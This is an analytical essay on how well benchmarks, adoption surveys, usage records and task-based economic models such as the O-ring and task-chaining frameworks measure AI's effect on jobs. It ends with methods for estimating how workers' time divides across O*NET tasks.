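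The most lopsided comparison comes from accounting. *Human Baselines for Benchmarks* (Barton, 2026) describes a test by Mercor, which sells evaluation data to AI developers and so has a commercial interest in showing that its tests matter. Mercor hired 12 junior accountants, all licensed CPAs (the US qualification), with an average of about five and a half years' experience. They worked without AI on four month-end scenarios, simplified from Mercor's own accounting benchmark. Each scenario required them to search a company's files for the right numbers, do the calculations and deliver a table of results.

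The accountants averaged about 37%, and their best attempts reached about 90%. Most of their attempts took between half an hour and three hours. Claude Opus 5 scored 100% on all 20 of its attempts and finished each in under ten minutes. Mercor had planned to measure how much AI helps an accountant, but an accountant cannot improve on a model that scores 100% on its own.

The licensed accountants' score of 37% partly reflects how the test was designed. The tasks were originally meant to make models fail, so the task writers hid realistic traps in the files, and one overlooked number could spoil most of the later answers. They had expected junior accountants to score only 30%. At work, an accountant knows the company's books from previous months and can ask a colleague about an odd figure, and a supervisor may catch what both of them miss. Barton acknowledges that the test left out these supports,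 client communication and much else in the job. The test is good evidence that Claude can follow complicated instructions through a large set of files more reliably than a person working alone, and many office jobs include some work of this kind.

Models are further from the maximum score on other professional benchmarks. On the leaderboard in Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks*, the best model scored 75.5% on multi-hour tasks in investment banking, corporate law and consulting. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) reported a top score of 12% in *GDPx*, which tests very hard work in fields such as chip design, quantitative trading and biology. They chose fields where they expect advanced AI to earn the most and deliberately left out government, real estate and insurance. The low scores on *GDPx* therefore show that models have much room to improve, but not that models fail at the ordinary tasks most office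 workers do.

### How many workers use AI for each task

To measure how much workers use generative AI, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, surveyed nearly 14,000 employed Americans in four waves between August 2025 and May 2026. Nobody can answer questions about thousands of tasks, so the survey first identified each person's occupation and then showed them the ten most important work activities that O*NET lists for it. Respondents marked the activities they do, and then those for which they regularly use generative AI.

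The result is an adoption rate for each task, which is the share of workers doing the task who use AI for it. Bick and colleagues call current use "widespread but shallow". Four in five occupations had adoption rates above 20%, but only one in six exceeded 70%. Two in five tasks had rates above 20%, and none exceeded 70%.

Exposure ratings predicted these adoption rates only moderately, accounting for between 7% and 44% of the variation across tasks, depending on the rating used. Use lags well behind exposure in clerical work, and Bick and colleagues think this may be because of modest technical skills and rules on compliance and data privacy. Adoption was higher than expected in occupations where people have a lot of autonomy. These workers can start using a tool without asking permission, and they may also benefit more from getting additional work done.

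These figures count people, not hours. A lawyer who uses AI to summarise a document once a week and one who does so all day both count as users for that task. Time savings could be even more uneven than the adoption rates.

The survey also shows that people doing the same task differ widely in whether they use AI. Exposure ratings miss this variation because they give each task a single score. Experience seems to be part of the reason, since people who had used AI for longer applied it to more of their tasks. Workers whose jobs include a task with high adoption were also more likely to use AI for their other tasks. Bick and colleagues suggest that learning to use AI takes a one-time effort, which people make for one clearly useful application and then benefit from on other tasks. If so, AI use should keep spreading within occupations even if the models stopped improving.

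### Anthropic's measure of observed exposure

AI companies can also see what their customers do with the models. In *Labor Market Impacts of AI* (2026), Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory of Anthropic combined records of Claude use with O*NET and the exposure ratings of Eloundou and colleagues. Their measure, observed exposure, is the share of an occupation's work that AI could in theory speed up and that people already use Claude for.

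A task counts toward observed exposure only if it is rated as one a language model could help with and it appears often enough in work-related use of Claude. Tasks that Claude carries out automatically get full weight, and tasks on which it assists a person get half. Massenkoff and McCrory then average across the occupation's tasks, weighting each by an estimate of the time it takes. If a job has ten tasks that take equal time, all feasible for AI, and Claude automates two and assists with four, observed exposure is (2 + 4 × ½) ÷ 10, or 40%.

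In computer and mathematical occupations, the theoretical figure is 94% and the observed figure is 33%. Computer programmers are the most exposed occupation, at 75%, while 30% of workers are in occupations with no observed exposure, such as cooks and lifeguards. Authorising drug refills and sending prescription information to pharmacies is rated as fully exposed, but Massenkoff and McCrory had never seen Claude do it. They suggest that legal limits, specialised software and requirements for human checking keep some feasible tasks out of the usage data, and that in other cases the models may not be good enough.

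However, slow adoption explains only part of the gap between 94% and 33%. Assistance gets half weight, so a job in which people used Claude as an assistant on every task would have an observed exposure of only 50%. The usage data also cover only one company's models, so they leave out work that people do with ChatGPT or Gemini. And the theoretical figure relies on the 2023 judgments of what models could do, so the problems with those ratings affect it too.

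Bick and colleagues raise a further problem with usage records. A company can read a chat but usually doesn't know the user's occupation, so its classifiers tend to put chats under generic headings. More than 15% of ChatGPT conversations are classified as editing written materials, although only 2.4% of workers are in occupations for which O*NET lists that activity. A lawyer's chat about revising a contract and a scientist's chat about revising a paper are both put under that heading. When Bick and colleagues compared task-level figures from their survey with those from Claude, ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot, no two of the four sources had a correlation above 0.4. Researchers agree that use falls well short of the theoretical maximum, but they don't yet agree on which tasks account for the shortfall.

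### Why earlier technologies took so long to pay off

A gap between capability and use wouldn't be unusual. Patwardhan and colleagues note that electricity, aeroplanes and computers took years or decades to spread through the economy because regulations, habits and procedures had to change. They cite the economist Paul David, who in 1990 compared the slow effect of computers with that of the electric dynamo. They also cite Robert Solow, who remarked in 1987 that computers seemed to be everywhere except in the productivity statistics.

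The standard example of slow adoption is the electrification of factories. A steam-powered factory drove its machines from a central engine through shafts and belts, so the machines had to stand where the shafts could reach them. Many owners first used electricity just to replace the engine, which saved some fuel and changed little else. The larger gains came once each machine had its own motor and engineers could arrange the floor to suit the flow of work. This required new buildings and new training, and owners were reluctant to scrap equipment that still ran.

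Suppose Claude produces a company's month-end accounts in ten minutes, but the invoices still arrive by e-mail over several days and a manager still approves the result on Friday. The accountant saves an afternoon, but the company still closes its books on the same day as before. To gain more, the company would have to change how invoices come in and who approves what. OpenAI made a similar argument about its own customers in *The state of enterprise AI* (2025), which drew on the history of steam engines and semiconductors to argue that most of the value comes after firms turn a capability into uses at scale.

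The historical argument explains how a powerful technology could have small effects for a long time, but it can't show that AI is such a technology. Electricity and computers are famous examples because they eventually had large effects. A tool that never fitted the work would also spread slowly at first, but it would then be forgotten. The argument also partly supports critics of benchmarks. If firms have to redesign jobs before AI helps much, then doing a packaged task as well as a professional isn't enough to do the job as it exists now.

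### Whether low use means the tools don't fit the work

Workers may have good reasons not to use AI that capability tests miss. An accountant, for example, might find that explaining a client's affairs to a model takes longer than writing the letter without it. Mertens and colleagues accept that in practice it may be difficult, costly or against regulations to give a model the information their test supplied, and that this could rule out AI for some tasks. Bick and colleagues discuss a study of German workers by Lindenlaub and others (2026), who attribute low adoption in some highly exposed occupations to people still being better at the work or AI being too costly to use.

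The best reply to this objection is that AI use varies among workers with the same tasks. If AI didn't fit a task, few of the people who do that task would use AI regularly, yet on many tasks a sizeable minority does. But two people can do the same O*NET task under very different conditions, which weakens this reply. One accountant may have clean digital records and a permissive employer, while another has boxes of receipts and clients who forbid outside software, so both could be making the right choice even if only the first uses AI.

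OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* (2026), by Elliott Mokski and Suproteem Sarkar, compares 19 types of business department to examine whether use grows fastest where models improve most. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Business Requests to Frontier Reasoning Models Tripled in Seven Months* (2026), weekly requests to OpenAI's most advanced models rose 3.5-fold per active business user between April and November 2026, while all requests rose only 1.4-fold. Departments tended to shift towards the advanced models faster if GPT-5.6 had improved more at their work, as measured by GDPval. The correlation was 0.34, so benchmark gains accounted for about 12% of the variation, and with only 19 departments a correlation that size could easily be chance. Counting requests per active user also leaves out everyone who doesn't use the tools.

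The GDPval time estimates suggest that the case for calling adoption slow has grown stronger over time. Professionals who tried GPT-4o first lost time on average, so avoiding it for such tasks was sensible. GPT-5 saved about a tenth of the working time, which is easy to miss and may not justify the effort of learning a new tool. Only the 2026 models have estimated savings on these tasks large enough that continued low use would look like a delay. Many workers who gave up on AI in 2024 were probably right to, and may not have tried it again since.

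## The view that a job is more than the sum of its tasks

The arguments about skewed tests and slow adoption both treat a job as a list of tasks. Better tests would cover more of the list, and faster adoption would apply AI to more of it. Other researchers, many of them economists, object that the tasks in a job depend on one another, so adding up a model's scores on the tasks doesn't show how well it would do the job. Someone also has to connect the tasks, for instance by remembering, when writing a report on Thursday, what the client said on Monday. If these researchers are right, models could score well and still have small effects, even where the tests sample the right tasks and workers have adopted the tools.

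In *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, Imas explains that adding up scores assumes tasks are separable, meaning that automating one task has no effect on how well the worker does the others. Exposure indices depend on this assumption, and so does the speed-up formula, in which the rest of the job takes as long as before.

Marginal Revolution's *The import of cross-task productivity* (2026) quotes a simple counterexample from the economist Philip Trammell. Suppose a programmer spends four hours writing code and four hours debugging it. An AI that writes the code instantly would cut the day to four hours if debugging took no longer than before. But people are slower at debugging code they didn't write. If the programmer is half as productive at it, debugging takes eight hours and the AI saves no time.

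Three things can hold a job together, according to a summary of research published by Princeton: knowledge that carries over from one task to another, the need to synchronise actions, and outcomes that can only be measured jointly. When a patient recovers, for example, nobody can say how much was due to the diagnosis and how much to the conversation that persuaded the patient to take the medicine. Garicano, Li and Wu (2026), in *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle*, argue that labour markets therefore "price jobs, not tasks". If a job can be split up with little loss, AI takes over some of its tasks and the job becomes narrower. Otherwise, AI improves the worker's performance but doesn't replace the worker.

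### The O-ring model

The standard model of tasks that depend on one another dates from 1993, when the economist Michael Kremer published the O-ring theory. It takes its name from the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. Kremer assumed that every step has to go well for the product to have value, so the qualities of the tasks multiply:

output = *q*₁ × *q*₂ × … × *q*ₙ

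Suppose each *q* is the chance of doing a task correctly and a job has ten tasks. A worker who gets each task right 90% of the time gets all ten right about 35% of the time. At 95% per task, this rises to about 60%. A test of single tasks would show a five-point gap between these workers, but the more accurate one produces 72% more. Average scores can also mislead. In this model, an AI that is perfect at nine tasks and useless at the tenth averages 90% but produces nothing when working alone.

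Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, applied this model to AI. As Imas sets it out, a worker has *h* hours to divide among *n* tasks, and the quality of each task is the hours spent on it multiplied by a constant, *a*. With the time spread evenly, output is (*ah*/*n*)ⁿ. The firm can also rent a machine that does a task at a fixed quality, θ. If machines take over *k* tasks, the worker spreads the same hours over the tasks that remain, and output becomes

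θᵏ × (*ah*/(*n* − *k*))ⁿ⁻ᵏ

Suppose a job has five tasks and a 40-hour week, and each hour spent on a task adds 0.1 to its quality. Without AI, the worker spends eight hours on each task and reaches a quality of 0.8. The AI also does each task at a quality of 0.8, so it is no better than the worker at any of them.

| Tasks automated | Hours on each remaining task | Quality of each remaining task | Output |
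|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 0.8 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 10 | 1.0 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 13.3 | 1.33 | 1.52 |
| 3 | 20 | 2.0 | 2.05 |
| 4 | 40 | 4.0 | 1.64 |
| 5 | none | none | 0.33 |

Automating one task more than doubles output, from 0.33 to 0.80. If the tasks were separable, saving a fifth of the week would allow only 25% more output. The difference comes from what Gans and Goldfarb call the focus mechanism, in which the worker moves the eight freed hours to the other four tasks and the resulting improvements multiply. In this example, handing the task to the AI raises output as long as the AI's quality is above 0.33, which is much lower than the worker's. Below that level, the improvements in the other tasks don't make up for the AI's worse work.

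The same example shows why firms may adopt AI for several tasks at once or not at all. Suppose each machine costs the equivalent of 0.55 units of output. Automating one task gains only 0.47 units, so a manager who tried the tools one at a time would reject each of them. Automating two tasks together gains 1.19 units and costs 1.10, so it is worth doing.

These gains are too large to take literally. The model lets quality rise in proportion to time without limit, but a lawyer who spends 40 hours on a contract instead of eight doesn't produce a contract five times as good. If quality in the example could not rise above 1, automating the first task would still bring output to 0.80. Automating a second would then lower it to 0.64 and leave the worker with ten spare hours, because the remaining tasks would already be at maximum quality. The value of the worker's extra attention has to be measured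 job by job. A field experiment in *Automation Enables Specialization* found that supermarket cashiers scanned over 10% faster when they no longer had to take payments.

Gans and Goldfarb conclude that exposure indices will overstate job losses where tasks depend on one another, and that workers' income can rise when AI takes over part of a job. Whether employment also rises depends on how much more customers buy when prices fall. In Imas's example, ten workers each make one calculator a day, and then each becomes able to make ten. If customers don't want more calculators at the lower price, the firm needs only one of the workers.

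### Why the order of tasks matters

The O-ring model says nothing about the sequence in which people do their tasks. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, put the sequence at the centre of theirs. They divide a piece of work into steps, and a person can either do a step by hand or give it to an AI and check the result. When several AI steps follow one another, the person checks only the last. Such a run is called a chain, and its expected cost in working time is

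time to prompt and check the last step ÷ product of the success rates of all its steps

Dividing by the AI's success rate accounts for the person repeating the attempt until it succeeds. If checking takes 30 minutes and the AI succeeds 90% of the time, a step takes 30 ÷ 0.9, or about 33 minutes, on average.

One of their illustrations is a data scientist who defines a business question, fetches the data, builds an analysis, drafts a report and presents the findings. To put numbers on it, suppose each step takes an hour by hand, and prompting and checking the AI takes half an hour. The AI succeeds 90% of the time at fetching, analysing and drafting, but only 10% of the time at defining the question and presenting. The three steps that suit the AI are adjacent, so they can form a chain. The chain takes 30 ÷ (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9), or 41 minutes on average, and the two manual steps take two hours.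 The whole job falls from 300 minutes to 161.

Now suppose another team does five steps with the same times and success rates, but in a different order. The AI fetches the data, a client reviews it, the AI runs the analysis, a manager decides which findings matter, and the AI drafts the report. Each AI step now ends in a handover to a person, so each needs its own check. The three checks take 100 minutes, and the whole job takes 220. The AI would get the same benchmark scores on both sets of steps, but it saves the first team 139 minutes and this one only 80.

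In an example by Demirer and colleagues, whether a firm uses AI at all depends on the order of the steps. Two of the four steps suit the AI moderately well. A person takes eight units of time to do each one by hand, while each AI attempt takes six units to check and succeeds 70% of the time. If the two steps are separated, each takes 6 ÷ 0.7, or about 8.6 units, with AI, so the person does them by hand. If they are adjacent, the AI can do them as a chain, which takes 12.2 units instead of 16.

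Chaining can even make it worthwhile to give the AI a step it does badly. In another of their examples, the AI succeeds at the middle step of three only 30% of the time, and having a person do that step would take less time. But the step before it takes a person a long time and is easy for the AI. Chaining all three takes 15.6 units of time, compared with 35.4 if each step were assigned separately to whichever option takes less time. The chain fails about three times in four, but each new attempt requires only another look at the final output. Someone who had only the AI's score for the middle step would have predicted that a person would keep doing it.

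This result depends on how well people can check a long chain. In the model, the person always notices a failure, and checking the end of a long chain takes no longer than checking one step. Demirer and colleagues show that the result still holds with some extra checking time, as long as it is less than the step would take on its own. Missed errors are a bigger problem. Someone who reads only the finished report may not see that the AI fetched the wrong year's data, so the arrangement that takes the least time may also be the one most likely to let a mistake through.

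### Testing the chaining model

To test the model, Demirer and colleagues had to know the order in which people do their tasks, which O\*NET doesn't record. They asked a language model, GPT-5-mini, to put each occupation's tasks in the most reasonable order. They also used a catalogue of business processes, such as procurement and order management, in which practitioners had written down the order. The catalogue contains 13,482 steps in 525 groups. They used the 2023 exposure ratings to identify which tasks AI could help with, and Anthropic's records of Claude use to identify where people were already using it.

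Runs of consecutive tasks done with AI were longer than chance would produce, but still short. They averaged 1.45 tasks in O\*NET occupations and 1.16 steps in the business processes, so more than half consisted of a single task or step.

A task was also more likely to involve AI if the task next to it did. The raw difference was about 11 percentage points, which fell to between 4 and 6 points once the researchers adjusted for differences between groups of occupations or kinds of activity. That is still sizeable, since people used AI for only 13% of O\*NET tasks. Habit could explain part of the difference, because Bick and colleagues found in their survey that workers who use AI for one task tend to use it for others. But habit should also affect tasks two places away, and the researchers found no effect there after the same adjustments.

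Evidence on scattering is mixed. Among business processes with the same share of AI-suited steps, those where these steps were more scattered used AI less. The researchers could not detect this pattern among O\*NET occupations, although an earlier abstract by Demirer and colleagues had reported it at the level of jobs. The researchers suspect that the task order supplied by GPT-5-mini was too imprecise. Many occupations may also have no fixed order, since a nurse's tasks, for example, depend on who needs help next. The business-process data are limited too, because the researchers had to take the AI labels from the most similar O\*NET tasks, which left only 4% of the steps marked as done with AI. All of these results are correlations, so they don't show that rearranging a workflow would cause people to use more AI.

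### Exposure spread across a job or concentrated in a few tasks

The most direct evidence that average scores leave something out comes from employment records. *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market* (Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2025) used résumés and job advertisements from 2010 to 2023 to identify the AI applications firms had built, then measured how closely each application resembled the O\*NET tasks of the firm's workers. Exposure in this study therefore depends on what employers had built, rather than on whether a rater thought AI could speed up a task.

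Hampole and colleagues calculated the mean exposure across each occupation's tasks in each firm, along with its concentration, which measures how far the exposure falls on a few tasks. Suppose two occupations have ten tasks each. In the first, every task has an exposure of 0.2. In the second, two tasks have an exposure of 1 and the other eight have none. The mean is 0.2 in both, but only workers in the second occupation have unexposed tasks to move their time to.

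A customer service chatbot resembles the first case, because it affects most of what a service agent does, while software that files expense reports resembles the second. Liu, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025) make the same comparison with automatic telephone switching, which replaced nearly everything an operator did and sharply reduced demand for operators.

Firms don't adopt AI at random, so a simple comparison could confuse the effects of AI with the reasons for adopting it. To get around this, Hampole and colleagues used the universities each firm had traditionally hired from. If those universities started producing more AI graduates, AI became cheaper for the firm for reasons unrelated to the firm's own prospects. By this method, a one-standard-deviation rise in mean exposure reduced an occupation's share of the firm's employment by about 14.5% over five years. An equal rise in concentration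 increased that share by about 7.5%, offsetting roughly half of the loss.

The overall effect on employment was small, partly because exposure was concentrated in a few of each job's tasks and partly because firms that adopted AI grew faster. Within firms, employment in highly exposed, well-paid occupations fell by about 3.1% relative to the least exposed ones, but the growth of AI-adopting firms slightly more than offset this. The data mostly predate generative AI, which can help with many more of the tasks in an office job. If exposure has since spread to most tasks, workers will be less protected than they were.

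Concentration is about how many of a job's tasks AI affects, while clustering in the chaining model is about whether those tasks come one after another. A job can have both, as when AI takes over three consecutive steps out of twenty and the worker spends more time on the other seventeen.

AI's effect on a job depends on which tasks it removes as well as how many. Harford (2025), in *Whose job is safe from AI?*, describes the economists David Autor and Neil Thompson's comparison of accounting clerks and inventory clerks. Both used to spend much of their time on arithmetic, compiling tables and spotting discrepancies. Computers took over this work in both jobs, so a list of automated tasks would have looked much the same for each, but wages rose for accounting clerks and fell for inventory clerks. Gans, in *The Last Ten Per Cent*, explains how this can happen. When software removes the routine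 part of a job, the remaining work is harder and fewer people can do it, whereas removing the part that required expertise lets more people qualify for what is left.

### Task lists that assume a human worker

All of these studies still take their tasks from lists like O\*NET's, and some critics doubt that such lists suit machines. A task statement describes what a person does, so it leaves out the abilities a person can be assumed to have. One O\*NET statement reads "Supervise and participate in kitchen and dining area cleaning activities". A person who does this can also see that a floor is still dirty, work out who should have cleaned it and decide whether to mention it now or after the lunch rush. The statement includes none of these abilities, but a developer building an AI for this one task would have to supply them all.

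Task lists can also include work that a machine would make unnecessary. The statement "Cancel letter or parcel post stamps by hand", for example, describes a human way of reaching a result that sorting machines reach differently. Similarly, electronic road tolls replaced toll collectors without automating the counting of change. A benchmark for toll collectors would have tested that skill, but a poor score would not have shown that the job was safe. Task lists can therefore mislead both by leaving out abilities that people bring to every task and by including activities that exist only because people do the work.

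A reader commenting on Gans's essay argues that exposure scores depend on tasks being stable units that researchers can count, but if firms redraw jobs in the ways Gans describes, the organisation of work determines where one task ends and the next begins. Gans gives the example of a radiologist whose job combines reading images with advising other doctors. If AI starts to read the images, the hospital might add supervising the AI to the radiologist's job or create a separate post for it, and in either case the previous year's task list would no longer fit.

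The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, quoted in Willison (2025), also uses radiology as his main example. Radiologists had embraced AI and their numbers were still growing, although he knew of no task that they had been found to do better than AI. He suggests that the idea of jobs as bundles of tasks may be incomplete. Most people would deny that their own job could be split into well-defined tasks and automated piece by piece, but they find this plausible for jobs they know less well.

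The Princeton summary explains the same case in terms of tasks. It lists talking to patients, consulting surgeons and deciding hard cases as parts of a radiologist's work. If these tasks account for the continued demand for radiologists, then tests and task lists are incomplete, and better ones would fix the problem. If radiologists would still be needed after AI had matched them at all of these tasks, no list would be enough. The growth in the number of radiologists doesn't show which is true, because rules about who may sign a diagnosis and rising demand for scans could also explain it.

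The criticism most weakens precise claims about evaluations, such as the claim that benchmarks cover some exact percentage of an occupation. A task list is still a reasonable guide to where AI might be useful. Gans thinks that crossing exposed tasks off a list gives a poor forecast, but he still considers tasks the right place to start.

### Why the effects could arrive suddenly

The models in this section explain why AI's effects have been small so far, but they don't imply that the effects will stay small. In the programming example, an AI that writes code saves no time, but a later model that can also debug frees the whole eight-hour day at once. *Workflows and Automation* (Trammell, 2026) generalizes this. When doing one task teaches workers how to do another, they will keep doing some tasks that AI could do, because they need the practice. Automating the first few tasks in such a group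 therefore has little or no effect on output, and automating the rest has a larger effect.

Demirer and colleagues find similar thresholds as AI becomes more reliable. In one example, two steps take 14 units of time by hand. As AI quality rises from 0.5 to about 0.92 on a scale that ends at 1, the time falls only to 10.3, because the firm uses AI just for the easier step. Above 0.92, the firm does better by having AI do both steps in a chain, and the time falls to 4 at a quality of 1. Most of the saving comes from the last tenth of the scale, so someone who measured the effect at 0.9 and extended the trend would badly underestimate the remaining saving.

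Firms also have more reason to automate the last task in a job than the ones before it. Imas gives the example of a task that costs $10 million to automate. A firm that automates it must still pay the worker's salary if the worker has 19 other tasks, but saves the salary if it is the only task left. Imas is therefore more worried about truck drivers, whose work consists mainly of one task, than about consultants, even though consultants have much higher exposure ratings. A reader commenting on the essay concludes that office workers may become steadily more valuable as AI takes over their other tasks, and then lose their jobs abruptly.

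How sudden this would be depends partly on the cost of going from partial to full automation. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026) argues that each further gain in an AI's accuracy is more expensive than the one before, so for most tasks this last step is disproportionately expensive. On this account, many firms would automate only part of the work and keep a person for the rest. Gans reports that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, described the hopeful version of this in May 2026, saying that if AI does 90% of a job, "everyone does the 10 percent". But people can only fill their week with that 10% if doing more of it, or doing it better, is worth paying for.

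Firms may not have to wait until AI can do the last step, because they can also rearrange the work. In the second of the two five-step teams, the client could set rules for acceptable data in advance, and the manager could choose the findings from the finished draft. The three AI steps would then follow one another, and the job would take 161 minutes instead of 220 with the same AI. AI can also make handovers between people easier, for example by summarising one worker's progress for the next. According to Gans's *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* (2026), AI that preserves context in this way could change how firms divide work into jobs without automating any of it.

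Even if AI makes handovers cheaper, jobs could become either broader or narrower, according to Demirer and colleagues. They give the example of a professor who wipes the board during a lecture. The university pays a professor's wage for this chore because holding up the lecture to find and instruct someone else would cost more. If handovers became cheap, firms could split off many such chores. But AI also reduces the skill that some tasks require, which makes it cheaper to let one person do a broad range of them. The outcome depends on which effect is larger.

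Here the view comes close to the argument about slow adoption. If firms can remove most of the coordination from a job by redesigning it, then tasks depend on one another only because of how the work is currently organised, and the obstacle is the time it takes to reorganise it, as it was in factories built around a steam engine. But some dependence would remain however the work was organised. A client may see the first results, realise that the question was wrong, and send the work back to the beginning, and no one could have written a rule for that in advance.

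## How much working time existing benchmarks cover

A gap in the benchmarks matters more when people spend much of their week on the untested work. Counting test items or task statements doesn't show how much time people spend on each task. Suppose a job has ten tasks, and drafting reports takes 55% of the week while each of the other nine takes 5%. A benchmark that tests only report drafting would cover more of the working hours (55%) than one that tests all nine other tasks (45%).

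If *s* is a task's time share, and *c* is 1 when some benchmark covers the task and 0 when none does, the two measures for a job with *n* tasks are

share of tasks covered = (*c*₁ + *c*₂ + … + *c*ₙ) ÷ *n*

share of hours covered = *s*₁*c*₁ + *s*₂*c*₂ + … + *s*ₙ*c*ₙ

They are equal only if covered and uncovered tasks take the same amount of time on average. The same formulas apply to exposure, with *c* marking the tasks that AI could speed up.

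O\*NET has no values for *s*, so most researchers have weighted tasks by one of its other ratings. *Estimating Time Spent on Work Tasks* (Hatgis-Kessell, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of how these ratings can mislead. Barbers rate both cutting hair and cleaning their instruments as highly important, but they probably spend far more time cutting hair. A professor may spend a good part of the week on e-mail but consider it unimportant. The split between core and supplemental tasks, which Eloundou and colleagues used, accounts for only 1.3% of the variation in Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' time estimates.

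### Estimating hours from frequencies and rankings

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues split the time a worker spends on a task into two parts:

hours per day on a task = times per day × hours each time

The researchers use O\*NET's frequency ratings to estimate how many times a day workers do each task. They count "Hourly or more" as 7, "Several times daily" as 2 and "Daily" as 1. They convert the less frequent categories to fractions, adjusted for the usual working hours and weeks in each occupation. Workers who never do a task count as 0, so a task that half of an occupation's workers do daily and the other half never do has a frequency of 0.5.

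To estimate how many hours each task takes on a single occasion, the researchers first asked a language model directly, but when they multiplied its answers by the O\*NET frequencies, the totals came to more hours than people work. They therefore asked OpenAI's GPT-5.2 the easier question of which of two tasks takes longer each time. The model compared every pair of tasks within an occupation, or 190 pairs for a list of 20 tasks. The researchers discarded answers of "same" or "can't tell" and any answer to which the model gave a probability below 70%. They then combined the remaining answers into one ranking for the occupation with Copeland's method, a voting rule based on how many head-to-head contests each candidate wins.

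A ranking gives the order of the durations but not their size. To get hours, the researchers used a linear program, a standard method for finding the best set of numbers that satisfies a list of constraints. With *f* for a task's frequency and *w* for its duration in hours, the program for each occupation is

maximise *w*(longest task) − *w*(shortest task)

subject to

- *f*₁*w*₁ + *f*₂*w*₂ + … + *f*ₙ*w*ₙ = 7
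- *w*ᵢ ≥ *w*ⱼ + ε whenever task *i* ranks above task *j*
- no *w* is negative

The 7 is a daily budget of seven hours. The researchers chose seven instead of eight to leave an hour for lunch, breaks, commuting and any work missing from O\*NET's list. The small number ε is the minimum gap between neighbouring tasks in the ranking. The researchers maximised the difference between the longest and shortest tasks because they assumed that most occupations have some tasks that take much longer than others.

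Suppose an office worker answers seven phone enquiries, updates client records twice and writes one report each day. A report takes longer than a records update, which takes longer than a call. Let ε be half an hour. The table compares the program's solution with the result of another objective the researchers tried, which divides the day as evenly as the constraints allow.

| Task | Times per day | Hours per day, largest gap | Hours per day, most even split |
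|---|---|---|---|
| Answer an enquiry | 7 | 0 | 2⅓ |
| Update records | 2 | 1 | 2⅓ |
| Write the report | 1 | 6 | 2⅓ |

Both solutions use the same frequencies, ranking and budget, yet the report takes six hours in one and under two and a half in the other. Under the main objective, the phone calls get no time, because every minute moved from the shortest task to the longest widens the gap between them. The same reasoning applies to a list of any length, so the program, as written, always sets the shortest task's duration to zero.

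With three tasks, the program can divide the day in many ways. Most O\*NET occupations have about twenty tasks, and each adds a constraint that reduces the options. In 64% of occupations, the program could not satisfy all the constraints at once. In the office example, a minimum gap of two hours would make each records update at least two hours and the report at least four, so two updates and a report would take at least eight hours, exceeding the budget. When the constraints conflicted, the researchers dropped the ranking constraints for the shortest task, then for the next shortest, until a solution existed.

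Some of these conflicts may come from how the researchers treated similar tasks. They discarded a pair if GPT-5.2 judged the two durations to be the same, but both tasks stayed in the ranking, and the program kept the durations of neighbouring tasks at least ε apart. It would therefore have to assign different durations to two tasks that each take twenty minutes.

The whole procedure cost $250 in model fees and produced time shares for 876 occupations. Researchers could easily run it again as O\*NET changes.

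### Checking the estimates

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested how far the constraints determine the answer by searching each occupation for other solutions that satisfied them. They measured how far these were from the published solution as a straight-line distance between the two lists of daily hours. The largest distance they found for each occupation averaged 1.5 hours, which is about what results from moving an hour of the day from one task to another. An error of that size is large for a task that takes an hour a day. In the worst case the distance was 6.05 hours, equivalent to moving more than four hours. The researchers describe the range of solutions as small when they discuss these results, but as "non-negligible" when they list their limitations.

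They also compared the rankings with the judgment of workers in five occupations. They recruited 86 people through the online platform Prolific and kept the 52 who passed attention and consistency checks, 10 or 11 per occupation. These workers compared pairs of tasks from their own occupation, saw the ranking their answers implied, and could correct it. The researchers then combined the workers' rankings and measured agreement with Kendall's τ. This is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders.

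| Occupation | τ, program against combined workers | τ, average worker against combined workers |
|---|---|---|
| Human resources managers | 0.66 | 0.50 |
| Secretaries and administrative assistants | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| Lawyers | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| Software developers | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| Customer service representatives | 0.50 | 0.46 |

A τ of 0.50 means the rankings agree on the order of three pairs in four, and 0.66 means they agree on about five in six. The result for customer service representatives narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Overall, the program agreed with the combined ranking about as well as a typical worker did. This comparison is fairly demanding for the program because the combined ranking included each worker's own answers but not the program's.

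The workers judged only the order of the durations, but the method depends on how long each task takes. Three tasks that take 10, 20 and 30 minutes rank the same as three that take 10, 20 and 300 minutes. No worker reported how many hours they spent on each task, so the study does not directly check the time shares.

The other available comparison is with Tamkin and McCrory's estimates, published by Anthropic in 2025, which came from asking a language model how much time workers spend on each task. Across 16,510 tasks, the two sets of estimates had a rank correlation of 0.55, and one accounted for about 24% of the variation in the other. They agree on the general pattern but differ on many individual tasks. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because both sets rely on a language model for information about jobs. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also chose their 70% probability cut-off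 partly because it gave the highest correlation with Tamkin and McCrory's figures.

The researchers mostly accepted O\*NET's frequencies and checked a few for plausibility. According to these figures, for example, dental hygienists clean deposits from teeth 6.01 times a day and run community health clinics 0.001 times. But no task can have a frequency above 7 times a day, which is too low for work that people repeat dozens of times. A call-centre worker who takes 60 five-minute calls spends five hours on the phone. If only seven calls are counted, each would have to last 43 minutes to fill those five hours, and the ranking prevents this if calls are among the shortest tasks. The method therefore probably underestimates time spent on short tasks that people repeat all day.

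### Time shares based only on frequency

Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Measuring the Intensive Margin of Work*, avoid estimating durations by assuming that every task takes equally long each time. They convert O\*NET's categories into occurrences per year, from 1 for "Yearly or less" to 2,080 for "Hourly or more", and divide each task's count by the total for the occupation:

time share = occurrences of the task per year ÷ occurrences of all tasks per year

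For the office worker, the yearly counts are 2,080 for enquiries, 780 for records and 260 for the report. By these counts, enquiries take two-thirds of the time and the report takes a twelfth, or 35 minutes of a seven-hour day. In the linear program's main solution, the report takes six hours.

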